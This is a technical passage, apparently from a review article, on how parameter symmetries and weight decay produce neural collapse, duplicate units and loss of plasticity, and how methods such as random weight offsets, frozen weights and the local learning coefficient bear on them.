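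The solution also has a threshold at c = 1/K, where c = √(nγ_Wγ_H). Below it, the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln(1/c − K + 1). For ten classes, this margin is about 4.5 at c = 0.01 and falls to zero at c = 0.1, where all activations become zero.

The model has a rotation symmetry between W and the activations, and the corresponding mirror symmetries explain why some directions disappear. In a layer of 512 units with ten classes, 503 directions disappear. The remaining nine are arranged regularly because the classes are treated equally, which is not a symmetry of the weights.

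When classes differ in size, the mirror symmetries stay the same, but the class averages no longer form a regular simplex. This can be seen by replacing the cross-entropy with the squared loss ½‖WH − Y‖² and giving W and H the same penalty γ. Here H holds the activations, and the target in Y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The singular value of WH for a class with nₖ images is then √nₖ − γ, or zero if that is negative. With γ = 5, a class with 400 images reaches 75% of its target score and one with 100 images reaches 50%, while a class with 25 images or fewer loses its direction.

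The free-features model leaves out how a real network reaches a collapsed representation. Real training penalises the earlier layers' weights, not the activations, and those layers cannot produce arbitrary activations. The symmetry account fills part of this gap. It applies to any data and to hidden layers as well as the last layer, allows noise as a second cause of collapse, and implies that SGD cannot restore a direction that has gone exactly to zero.

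*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that duplicating or rescaling hidden units changes how much each feature contributes to the inner products between activations without changing the network's function. The function alone therefore cannot determine the simplex, which must result from weight decay, noise or the starting point.

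In deep linear networks, a symmetry can predict the geometry of the representations. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers deep linear networks of different widths and depths that learn the same noisy task. Once SGD reaches its balance point along the symmetry's orbits, every hidden layer of one network has the same activations as every hidden layer of another, up to a rotation and an overall factor, even if a different invertible matrix first distorts each network's inputs. An experiment with two six-layer networks on MNIST found almost perfect alignment, but it used Adam, which the theorem does not cover. The alignment comes from noise-driven drift along a continuous symmetry, not from collapse onto a mirror.

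### Moving the target of weight decay

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang remove mirror symmetries with a method they call syre, which adds fixed random offsets to the weights. Before training, one draws a vector θ₀ of small random numbers and never changes it. The network computes its output with the weights θ + θ₀, while weight decay acts on θ alone:

ℓ(θ + θ₀; x, y) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

The network uses the weights φ = θ + θ₀, so the loss on the data is the same function of φ as before and the penalty is (γ/2)‖φ − θ₀‖². The mirrors of the loss still pass through zero, but weight decay now pulls φ towards θ₀. On a mirror, the only gradient in the perpendicular directions is the penalty's, −γPθ₀. This is almost never zero for a random θ₀, so the next step takes the weights off the mirror.

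If the loss has a countable number of mirrors, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove that the offsets remove all of them with probability one, under a mild assumption about the loss. The offsets are not sufficient for the infinitely many mirrors of a rotation symmetry. The full method therefore also multiplies each weight's decay by a slightly different random factor, so the penalty differs between directions. Their experiments leave this step out, even for networks with rotation symmetries, so the stronger guarantee does not apply to those experiments.

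The push away from a mirror is weak. For a layer of width d, the recommended standard deviation of the offsets is 0.01/√d, a hundredth of a common initial weight size. With d = 512 and γ = 0.0005, the push on a typical weight amounts to a gradient of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang found that offsets of up to 0.2/√d did not noticeably change the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, judged against the spread of ten ordinary runs.

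Weights can leave the symmetric subspace without learning the missing direction. In the two-weight model with s = 1 and γ = 1.2, ordinary training ends at zero. With both offsets set to 0.01, training ends at u = w ≈ 0.06, and the product is 0.0035, while the best slope is 1. A matrix with many such products would have full rank, but the training loss would be almost as high as after collapse.

Accuracy can also be misleading here, because a classifier is correct whenever the right class has the largest score, however small the scores are. In the example, the product has the correct sign for about 94% of random offsets, because the loss enlarges the helpful part of the offset sixfold and shrinks the other part. Offsets can therefore raise both rank and accuracy while barely changing the loss.

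Without weight decay, the offsets only shift the parameters and have no effect. Even with weight decay, they weaken the pull of noise but don't remove it. For the earlier data with targets 2.2 and −2, with η = 0.1, B = 1, γ = 0.01 and an offset of 0.01 across the mirror u = −w, the weights typically stay at a distance on the order of 0.001 from the mirror. They are no longer trapped, so runs of favourable examples can repeatedly carry them away.

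### Freezing some of the weights

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, break the exchange symmetry by freezing some of the weights. Each row of a weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit. In each row, they choose a different random set of entries and freeze them at random values. Two units then differ in weights that training cannot change, so they are no longer interchangeable. They prove that the method removes the exchange symmetry when the frozen values are zero. They expect it to remove rescaling symmetries as well but have not proved it. In practice, the frozen weights must be much larger than the trained ones, for example with a standard deviation of 1 compared with about 0.03.

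Their second method replaces the activation function with one that multiplies each unit's input by a sigmoid of a fixed random mixture of all the inputs to the layer. This removes both exchange and rescaling symmetries, but the method worked less well in their tests.

To measure the effect, Lim and colleagues trained two networks independently, averaged their weights, and compared the averaged network's test loss with the mean test loss of the original two. If the two networks have reached differently ordered copies of the same solution, their average usually performs poorly. The table gives the averaged network's excess loss.

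| Network and data | Ordinary | Units matched after training | New activation | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |

Frozen weights also made the loss fall steadily along the straight line from the initial to the trained weights in all 300 ResNets tested, compared with 26% of ordinary ones. These results show that symmetries shape the loss landscape, but not whether collapse disappears when they are removed, because the main experiments measure loss and accuracy rather than rank or duplicate units. Lim and colleagues also report that networks with broken symmetries can take longer to train.

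Even the effect on averaging is not universal. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) repeated the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ordinary networks, frozen weights and random offsets, using eight pairs of networks for each model. The result depended on the data, and breaking the weight symmetries was not enough to make the averaged networks perform well, so a network without an exact symmetry can still behave much as if it had one.

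Freezing failed in one direct comparison with the offsets. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained the regression in which every weight is a product uᵢwᵢ, with 200 inputs. Ordinary SGD and SGD with 30% of the weights frozen both lost inputs, while SGD with offsets lost none. The comparison is not quite fair to Lim and colleagues' method, which targets exchange symmetry and uses larger frozen weights. Random freezing also leaves some of the symmetry in place. If each weight has a 30% chance of being frozen, both factors remain trainable in about half of the products, and those products keep their mirror symmetry.

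### Which collapses disappeared

The offsets clearly keep training from stalling at an exactly symmetric starting point. Two-layer MNIST networks had stalled because many units began identical, but with offsets they reached the same training loss as networks with distinct units.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang also trained fully connected networks with four layers of 300 units on MNIST, varying the weight decay and the input scale. With strong decay or small inputs, the ordinary networks lost rank and accuracy, while the networks with offsets kept a higher rank and were clearly more accurate. Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, and the offsets also outperformed both methods of Lim and colleagues there.

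The MNIST experiment supports the claim that symmetry and weight decay remove units with weak signals. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang describe the loss of accuracy as neural collapse, but neural collapse usually accompanies high accuracy, and the experiment measured the rank of the first layer's activations, not the angles between class averages. They also observe that offsets shift the eigenvalues of the activations in proportion to the size of the offsets, so part of the increase in rank comes from the offsets themselves.

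The most informative numbers came from an experiment on dimensional collapse, in which Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-100. SimCLR adds two layers, called the projection head, and computes the loss on their output. After this training, they trained a linear classifier on the activations before and after the head. In the table, a direction counts as lost if its eigenvalue is below 10⁻⁵, and offsets are in units of 1/√d.

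| Offsets | Directions lost | Accuracy before the head | Accuracy after the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| 0.1, head only | 0% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| 0.01, head only | 0% | 46.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.1, all layers | 0% | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| 0.01, all layers | 0% | 45.4% | 32.4% |

By this count the collapse disappeared completely, and the accuracy after the head rose by 8.5 to 10.3 points. That is 35 to 42% of the original gap of 24.6 points, somewhat less than the "about 50%" that Ziyin, Xu and Chuang state. Most of the gap remained at full rank, so lost directions cannot be its only cause.

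The evidence on posterior collapse is harder to interpret. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained a variational autoencoder with 200 latent variables on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Collapse occurred at β = 10 according to their text and at β = 5 according to a figure caption. Offsets together with weight decay on the encoder raised the rank of its output and lowered the reconstruction error, but the example images come from a run with a weight decay of 1,000. The KL term can cause collapse without weight decay, so weight decay towards random offsets has to be strong enough to overcome it. Decay this strong probably holds the encoder weights close to their random offsets, and a random encoder still passes on information about its input. The experiment shows a way to prevent collapse, but it is weak evidence that the symmetry caused it.

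To test neural collapse itself, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, with and without offsets. They compared the activations before the last layer for ten images from each of the ten classes. Images of the same class had almost identical activations in the network without offsets, but visibly different activations in the network with them.

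Ziyin and colleagues write in the figure's caption that neural collapse "only happens when permutation symmetry is present", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. At this weight decay, both networks had low-rank activations with ten prominent eigenvalues, even though the offsets had removed the symmetry from one of them. The gaps between eigenvalues were smaller with offsets, and at ten times the weight decay the offsets suppressed most of the low-rank structure. Later in the paper, Ziyin and colleagues concede that neural collapse may have several causes.

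The free-features model also predicts that offsets restore variation within classes. If the penalty pulls each hᵢ towards its own random vector instead of zero, the minimisation problem differs between images of the same class, and so does the solution. In a real network, random offsets in the earlier layers have a similar effect because they add a random function of the image to the activations. Both accounts predict the outcome, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

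### What else changes with the symmetry

Removing a symmetry also changes the optimisation problem. Adding offsets moves the point towards which weight decay pulls every weight, including weights that were not at risk of collapsing. Freezing weights reduces the number of trainable parameters and fixes the scale of the others. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that removing symmetries sometimes makes optimisation easier, so a network may perform better afterwards for reasons unrelated to collapse.

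A better control would change the penalty in the same way but keep the mirror symmetry. For the exchange of two units, this means giving both units the same random offsets. Weight decay then no longer pulls their weights towards zero, but swapping the units still leaves the loss and the penalty unchanged. Under the symmetry account, two such units can still become duplicates, while two units with different offsets cannot become exact copies. If variation within classes returned in both cases, the shifted penalty would explain the result, rather than the missing symmetry. No such control exists for the sign flip of a unit, because only a zero offset preserves that symmetry.

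## Duplicate units and the loss of the ability to learn new tasks

A network that has trained on one task sometimes learns the next one more slowly, or less well, than a freshly initialised network of the same design. Researchers call this effect loss of plasticity. They have measured it in networks that learn a sequence of tasks and in reinforcement learning, where the data change as the agent's behaviour changes. It can occur without catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at old tasks.

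Ziyin attributes loss of plasticity to symmetry. Weight decay or noise collapses some units or directions during the first task. SGD cannot restore them during the second, because once the weights enter a symmetric subspace, SGD keeps them there regardless of the data. The network's capacity can therefore only fall from task to task.

The argument is exact for weights on a symmetric subspace, but training usually brings them only close to it. In the two-weight model, suppose that η = γ = 0.1, the weights start near 0.1, and the first task has signal 0. Each step shrinks the weights by about 1%. If the task changes after 5,000 steps to one with signal 1, each step multiplies u + w by 1.09, and the weights regain their starting size after about 580 steps. This delay is finite and grows in proportion to the time spent on the first task, but rounding can make it permanent. In single precision,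 a common number format, values below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero, which happens here after about 10,000 steps on the first task. Units become exact duplicates much sooner, because two weights of similar size are rounded to the same value once they agree to about seven digits.

### Ten regressions in a row

Ziyin tested the argument on linear regression with 100 inputs. Each of ten tasks consisted of 100 new examples, whose targets were the average of the inputs plus random noise. Training on each task after the first started from the weights learned on the previous one. Ziyin compared a model with a single weight per input to one with a product of two weights per input, as in Ziyin's experiment on sparse regression. Both were trained using Adam without momentum and a batch size of 16.

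Ziyin counted the parameters whose gradient had vanished. The count stayed minimal in the plain model and rose steadily over the tasks in the product model. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 10⁻⁴ to the gradient at every step brought the count back to the plain model's level, as did adding a fixed random constant of the same variance to every weight.

The count of stuck parameters does not measure how well the model learns. All ten tasks share one underlying rule, so later tasks require learning nothing new. With 100 weights and 100 examples, plain regression can fit each dataset exactly, including its noise, so stuck weights might lower the error on new data. It is also puzzling that the fixed constants worked, because Ziyin's description of the experiment mentions no weight decay, and random offsets do not remove a mirror symmetry without it. The theory does predict the result for gradient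 noise.

### Frozen units and clones

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, first posted October 2025) generalizes the argument. It defines a trap as a set of parameter settings where the gradient is always tangent to the set, as it is on a symmetric subspace.

One such trap contains frozen units, such as dead ReLU units, whose incoming weights receive no gradient. A tanh unit with very large weights receives almost none, though the slope of tanh is never exactly zero. This trap depends on the data, because a new task can bring inputs that activate a dead ReLU unit.

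The other trap contains clones, which are units in the same layer with the same activation and the same backward signal on every example. Clones need not have identical weights. Take two clones A and A′ in one layer and two clones B and B′ in the next, with these weights between them:

| | to B | to B′ |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| from A′ | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If A and A′ both output h, then B and B′ both receive 0.8h. If the backward signal at B and B′ is δ, then A and A′ both receive 0.8δ. The gradient for each of the four weights is hδ, so an SGD step changes all four by the same amount. The row sums and column sums therefore stay equal, and the units remain clones.

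Joudaki and colleagues prove that this works for blocks of any size, as long as all row sums are equal and all column sums are equal in the weights between any two blocks of units. With two units per block, exchanging both pairs at once leaves the two-by-two table unchanged, so a reflection explains that case. With three or more, the weights can satisfy the condition without any such exchange symmetry, so these sets are another example of invariance that does not come from a reflection. Joudaki and colleagues also show that the property carries over from layer to layer in networks with convolutions, normalisation, residual connections and attention heads.

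Weight decay does not break the cloning under SGD with the same decay rate for every weight, although they caution that it might. Decay multiplies every row sum and column sum by the same factor, so equal sums stay equal. The gradient never changes the differences between weights within a block, but decay shrinks them. In the table, the gap of 0.6 falls to 0.22 after 10,000 steps with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.001. Weight decay thus gradually turns loose clones into strict duplicates. Adam with the penalty added to the gradient is an exception, because it rescales the decay of each weight differently.

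### Do clones stay together?

To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled its width so that every unit had a clone, and trained the larger network for 500 more epochs. They scored the clones by the share of variation in their activations that each block's average explained, with a score of 1 meaning perfect clones. In fully connected networks and vision transformers, neither SGD nor Adam separated the clones. Dropout did separate them in the fully connected networks.

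This persistence confirms that the set is invariant but does not show whether it attracts nearby weights. The experiments with added gradient noise test this by moving the weights off the set and tracking where training takes them next.

In the fully connected networks, one step with noise of 0.01 relative to the gradient norm was enough to start an escape, and stronger noise sped it up. The vision transformers left the set after a small disturbance but stayed close to it. Joudaki and colleagues conclude that such sets are often unstable or shaped like saddles.

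The noise is larger than it seems from the figure 0.01. The paper's formula adds to every weight's gradient a random number whose standard deviation is 0.01 times the length of the whole gradient vector. The doubled version of the default fully connected network has about a million weights, so the noise vector is about ten times as long as the gradient. Even so, if the set attracted strongly, the weights would have come back to it.

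The result is evidence against a strong and general pull toward duplicate units, but it doesn't rule out the pull that Chen and colleagues and Ziyin describe, for two reasons. Joudaki and colleagues used no weight decay, which the experiments on deep networks suggest is important. They also created the duplicates artificially after only 20 epochs, when making the units different would probably still have lowered the larger network's loss considerably. In a natural collapse, units merge where separating them would lower the loss very little. A fairer test would disturb duplicates that formed during ordinary training, then continue training once on the same task and once on a new one.

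Either a weak pull back to the set or a nearly flat loss in the directions leading away from it could explain why the transformers moved only a short distance. Joudaki and colleagues describe the curvature in these directions as an open question.

### Duplicates that form during a sequence of tasks

Joudaki and colleagues also looked for traps that arise without intervention. They divided Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into 40 tasks of five classes each. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on each task for 500 steps with Adam. As training accuracy declined, the share of dead or duplicate units rose and the rank of the activations fell, although the pattern depended on the architecture. Normalisation layers reduced both dead and duplicate units.

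These runs used no weight decay either, so decay cannot have produced the duplicates. Two units counted as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations exceeded 0.95, which is weaker evidence of duplication than equal weights.

To explain why duplicates form, Joudaki and colleagues prove a theorem about a single layer whose inputs follow a normal distribution. Under the theorem, a nonlinear activation function raises the effective rank of the correlations between units, unless every correlation is 0, 1 or −1. They infer that once the rank stops changing, units must be either uncorrelated or copies of each other, up to sign. This inference is weak because the theorem doesn't cover how training changes the weights. The next layer's weight matrix can also lower the rank again, so the rank can stay steady without any duplicates.

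A second experiment tested whether a network could recover. A small network had to predict a fixed function of a string of bits, some of which changed only occasionally, so the inputs drifted. During the first 2.5 million samples, SGD lowered the rank of the activations and the error rose. Joudaki and colleagues then switched to continual backpropagation, a method by Dohare and others that regularly replaces units that contribute little. The rank rose again, duplicate units diverged and the error fell. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it adds nothing to the output at first, but its outgoing weights receive a gradient and it can learn.

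Dropout, which had separated the artificial clones, had mixed or even harmful effects on this drifting task. Exact cloning is therefore at best an incomplete model of how plasticity declines. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that has escaped can then find solutions as good as a fresh network's.

### Two units that almost agree

Training produces near-duplicates far more often than exact ones, so it matters how long near-duplicates take to separate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, answer this for a network with two ReLU units and no biases:

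f(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + u₂·ReLU(w₂·x)

The input x is a random point in a disk of radius 2. In the first task, the target is ReLU of the first coordinate of x, which a single unit can compute. In the second, the target is the distance ‖x‖ from the centre. Two units that point in the same direction have a loss of at least 0.59 on the second task, while two that point in opposite directions reach about 0.19. A loss of 0.4 therefore shows that the units no longer point in the same direction.

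Training on the first task aligns the two units. With weight decay γ, the best output is the target multiplied by 1 − 2γ. The small remaining error pushes both units along the first coordinate just hard enough to balance the decay in that direction, but their components in other directions decay unopposed. The angle δ between the units therefore shrinks like e^(−γT), where T is the number of steps times η. Without weight decay, it would shrink only like 1/T. The units end up proportional but not necessarily equal, as expected for ReLU units under weight decay.

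On the second task, whether the units can separate depends on where they are active. Each ReLU unit is active on one half of the disk. Two units at angle δ disagree only on two thin wedges, which together contain a share δ/π of the inputs. Elsewhere, both units are silent or both are active. When both are active and the error is r, a step on that example changes the weights by

change in uᵢ = −ηr(wᵢ·x) and change in wᵢ = −ηr·uᵢx

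This linear map is the same for both units, so it keeps proportional units proportional. It also brings nearly proportional units closer together on average, at the rate γ. Only an input from the wedges can push them apart.

That push is strong because the error is large in the wedges. They lie along the edge of the active region, where the network's output is almost zero but the target ‖x‖ is not. Averaged over the disk, the wedges add 2/π ≈ 0.64 to the separation's growth rate. Subtracting the decay for γ = 0.05 leaves about 0.59.

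### Why gradient flow recovers and SGD does not

Gradient flow averages over all inputs, so every instant includes the contribution of the wedges, however thin they are. The angle grows exponentially from its starting value of about e^(−γT). Recovery therefore takes a time of

γT / (2/π − γ)

plus a constant, which is about 0.085T for γ = 0.05. This delay has the same form as the one in the two-weight model.

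SGD has to draw an input from the wedges first. The expected number of such inputs in a minibatch is Bδ/π. Until the first one arrives, the angle keeps shrinking by a factor of about 1 − ηγ per step. Adding up all future steps gives a finite total:

Bδ / (πγη)

If this number is well below one, the run will probably never draw a wedge input, no matter how long it continues. For a given weight decay, the outcome depends on Bδ/η, which Zhao and colleagues call the disagreement budget.

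In one run with T = 400, η = 0.001 and B = 16, the angle at the end of the first task was 1.67 × 10⁻⁸, so the expected number of wedge inputs was about 0.0017. Descent on the average loss reached 0.4 after a time of about 34. Four SGD runs from the same weights drew no wedge input, and their loss stayed near 0.6.

Zhao and colleagues prove that once the first task has lasted longer than a time of order log(B/η), SGD fails in this way with high probability. The failure lasts for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η, while a fresh network succeeds quickly. They also prove that if the first task's length T stays fixed and η becomes small enough, SGD recovers as gradient flow predicts. How small η must be depends on T, so no single step size is small enough for first tasks of every length.

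The simulations used 64 random starting points with η = 0.001 and B = 16. SGD trained all networks on the first task, and the outcome measured was how many reached a loss of 0.4 within a time of 200 on the second.

| Time on first task | Recovered, descent on the average loss | Recovered, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 64 | 59 |
| 300 | 64 | 20 |
| 400 | 64 | 7 |

The seven late recoveries began with units that pointed in nearly opposite directions. In each, one unit had shrunk almost to zero during the first task, so its direction had barely changed.

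The simulations also support the dependence on Bδ/η. With δ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.01, raising the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%. Longer training did not help in the same way. In five settings, no run recovered between a time of about 112 and the end at 450, although descent on the average loss needed a time of at most about 22 in the three cases reported. Runs that drew a wedge input usually recovered, because a single such input moves the units apart by order η/B. This raises the budget to order one, which makes several more wedge inputs likely.

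### Removing the decay or adding noise

Zhao and colleagues changed only the second phase in two further tests, starting from an angle of 10⁻⁵ with B = 16 and η = 0.01. By a time of 1,000, 4% of runs had recovered with weight decay of 0.05, 29% with 0.01, and about 98% without decay. Decay therefore makes the failure last, since without it the wedges keep nearly the same width and a run eventually draws an input from them.

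In the other test, they kept the decay at 0.05 and added a random number to every weight after each step. When the two units received independent noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, the recovery rate rose from 4% to 89%. When both received the same noise, it rose only to 5%. Noise helps here by making the units different. This supports Ziyin's first remedy and is consistent with the escape that Joudaki and colleagues observed after one noisy step.

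The attraction criteria for smooth networks, which use the curvature at the symmetric subspace, do not predict this outcome. Exactly on the subspace the wedges have zero width, so the average of the single-example curvatures implies capture. The curvature of the average loss implies escape. Neither depends on how long the first task lasted, which decides the outcome.

### From two units to a real network

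The model isolates one obstacle, which a wide network may avoid because its other units can still fit the new task when two are stuck together. Zhao and colleagues say it remains an open question when the share of inputs on which units respond differently controls a larger network's loss. Their theorem also covers only a set of starting points chosen so that the first task provably aligns both units, and random initialisation falls in that set about 1% of the time.

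This analysis leaves out biases, smooth activations and Adam. The formula δ/π extends to higher-dimensional inputs if their distribution is the same in every direction and the units have no biases. Biases shift the edges of the active regions, so one unit can be active while another is inactive even when their incoming weights are parallel. Smooth activations such as GELU replace the sharp edge with a gradual transition, and nobody has yet worked out how often SGD samples inputs in that transition. Adam does not in general keep units proportional when their weights differ in size.

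A fixed dataset could make the obstacle worse. If N examples are spread evenly in direction, the expected number in the wedges is Nδ/π. For N = 50,000, this is below one when δ is less than about 6 × 10⁻⁵. If no example lies in the wedges, even full-batch gradient descent cannot separate the units. Gradient flow recovers in the model only because it averages over every possible input.

### Other causes of plasticity loss

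Symmetry is one of several competing explanations for why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. Another is weight growth, which slows learning in networks with normalisation layers when there is no weight decay. Large weights can also push activations such as tanh into their flat regions. This saturation, which includes dormant ReLU units, is a separate explanation and does not require mirror symmetry.

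*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reports that Lewandowski and others attribute plasticity loss to a falling rank of the Hessian, meaning that the loss curves in fewer directions. *FIRE* (2026) cites a finding by Lyle and others that the loss on new data becomes more sharply curved as training on the current task continues, which makes optimisation unstable. Both explanations can be true at once because a Hessian can have a few very large eigenvalues while most of the others are near zero.

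The evidence does not single out any of these causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reviews studies from 2023 to 2025 that tested the usual indicators. Weight norm, dead units and the rank of weights or activations correlated with plasticity in some settings but not in others. Researchers also constructed examples in which low rank, dormant units or large weights were misleading indicators. Hessian rank and gradient norm were also insufficient on their own.

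Language models show the same mismatch. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), models with 5 to 83 million parameters often accumulated dormant units and collapsed attention heads as they lost plasticity, but the timing of these changes did not match the decline in performance. Average weight size kept rising while the models were still improving on the test tasks. Some models lost plasticity even when the data distribution did not change, so plasticity loss does not require a task switch. Every account of collapse described here could also operate without one.

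The indicators are hard to separate partly because they tend to change together. *FIRE* proves that keeping weight matrices close to isometries (maps that preserve lengths) limits the sharpness of the loss, keeps more units active and preserves the rank of the activations. A network whose weight matrices drift away from isometries can show all the symptoms at once. In the two-unit model, by contrast, each unit is active on half of all inputs, so neither would count as dormant, yet the network cannot learn the second task.

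Weight decay is the clearest point of disagreement. In the two-unit model, decay draws units together and keeps them from separating. Yet Han and colleagues conclude that decay improves plasticity, from the language-model experiments in which stronger decay lowered the rank of attention matrices. Dohare and others had also found that decay helps networks on sequences of tasks. If weight growth is the more serious problem in those networks, the benefit of limiting it could outweigh the loss of some directions.

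For training on sequences of tasks, Kumar and others proposed a penalty that pulls weights toward their initial values. This penalty could separate the two effects. It limits weight growth as ordinary decay does, but it also pulls near-duplicate units apart because their weights started from different values. If it preserved plasticity no better than decay toward zero with the same limit on growth, duplicate units would be a minor cause of plasticity loss. If it did much better and the number of duplicates also fell, that would be the first direct evidence for the symmetry account in networks of realistic size.

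## What collapse does to measured degeneracy

Counting vanished or duplicate units requires a cut-off for how small or how similar their weights must be. The local learning coefficient λ needs no cut-off, because it measures how far the weights around a trained point can vary while the loss stays almost the same. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models where many parameter settings give the same distribution. Collapse makes a network more degenerate, so λ should fall. The size of the drop depends on the shapes of the weight matrices, the activation function and where the weights were before the collapse.

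### Volume near a minimum

Let θ* be a local minimum of the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in a small ball around θ* whose loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by how this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to locate the weights when the tolerance halves.

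The loss ½θ² is below ε on an interval of length 2√(2ε), so λ = ½. Each further direction with positive curvature adds another ½. A minimum with positive curvature in all p directions therefore has λ = p/2, and its sharpness changes only c. The loss θ⁴ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. A direction in which the loss is constant adds nothing to λ.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss also preserves λ. The change scales volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so the exponent stays the same. All points on an orbit therefore have the same λ, so drift along the orbit cannot change it.

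### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameters near the trained point with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (κ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

where Lₙ is the loss on n training examples, β = 1/log n, and κ sets the strength of a pull that keeps the samples close to θ*. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − Lₙ(θ*))

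If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the density of parameters with excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Sampling multiplies this density by e^(−nβε), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. Watanabe introduced this choice of β in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012).

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small minibatch gradient steps and adds Gaussian noise to each one, so drawing a sample takes about as much compute as a step of SGD. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates agreed with exact values from a theorem by Aoyagi. Exact values are rarely available for other networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models.

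Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that Aoyagi's theorem gives the lowest λ among all solutions of a task, whereas this test used randomly chosen solutions, whose λ can be higher. They constructed solutions with known λ and compared five samplers. SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones, so comparing λ̂ before and after collapse would probably exaggerate the fall. Two variants with adaptive step sizes had less scatter but overestimated λ at typical solutions, which biases the comparison in the same direction. SGLD has also not been proven to sample correctly here, because the existing convergence theorems assume that gradients grow no faster than linearly, and linear networks with two or more layers violate this.

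### What a count of Hessian zeros leaves out

A simpler measure of degeneracy is the number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. Near a minimum, a change of variables can turn the loss into a sum of r squares, where r is the rank of the Hessian, plus a remainder that depends only on the other variables and has no second-order part. Then λ equals r/2 plus the contribution of the remainder, so it equals r/2 only if the remainder is constant.

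The two-weight model with signal s = 0 has the loss ½u²w² plus a constant. At the origin, all four entries of the Hessian are zero, and half the rank is 0. But the loss still rises when both weights move. Within the square where u and w lie between −1 and 1, the area with |uw| below δ is

4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)), with δ = √(2ε)

so λ = ½ and m = 2. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the loss curves upwards in one direction and is flat in the other, which gives λ = ½ and m = 1. Both points compute the zero function. When a shrinks to zero, the model reaches the symmetric point, the Hessian loses its last nonzero eigenvalue, and λ does not change. Only the logarithmic factor appears. At ε = 10⁻⁶ it makes the low-loss area about 7.6 times as large as the strip |w| < δ alone.

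A falling Hessian rank, which some studies link to loss of plasticity, is therefore compatible with a constant λ.

### One hidden unit

λ does drop when a unit with many inputs collapses. Suppose f(x) = a(w·x), where w has d components, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the target is zero. The excess loss is then ½a²‖w‖². If w = 0 and a ≠ 0, the loss curves upwards in all d directions of w, so λ = d/2. At the origin, λ is only ½ if d ≥ 2. The excess loss is below ε when |a|‖w‖ < δ, where δ = √(2ε). For each fixed a with |a| > δ, w must therefore lie in a ball of radius δ/|a|, whose volume is proportional to (δ/|a|)^d. Integrating over a gives a total volume proportional to δ, and so to √ε. With 100 inputs and w = 0, λ therefore falls from 50 to ½ when a reaches zero, although the output is zero throughout.

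The drop depends on which weights were zero before the collapse. If a = 0 and w ≠ 0, the loss curves only in the direction of a, and λ is already ½. Shrinking w to zero then leaves λ at ½.

With k outgoing weights u in place of the single weight a, the excess loss becomes ½‖u‖²‖w‖², and λ is d/2 where only w is zero, k/2 where only u is zero, and the smaller of the two at the origin. For a unit between two layers of width 512, all three values are 256, so if its incoming weights are already zero, its outgoing weights can also go to zero without changing λ. A vanished tanh unit behaves the same way because tanh(z) is close to z near zero.

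A vanished ReLU unit with a bias b, by contrast, adds nothing to λ. If no input has norm greater than R, the unit is inactive on every input whenever b < −R‖w‖. These settings form a cone that fills a fixed share of every small ball around the origin, so the low-loss volume in the unit's weights does not shrink to zero with ε. A dead unit with large weights also adds nothing to λ, even though it does not lie on any mirror, so a low λ does not prove that a unit lies on a symmetric subspace.

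### Duplicates and vanished units compared

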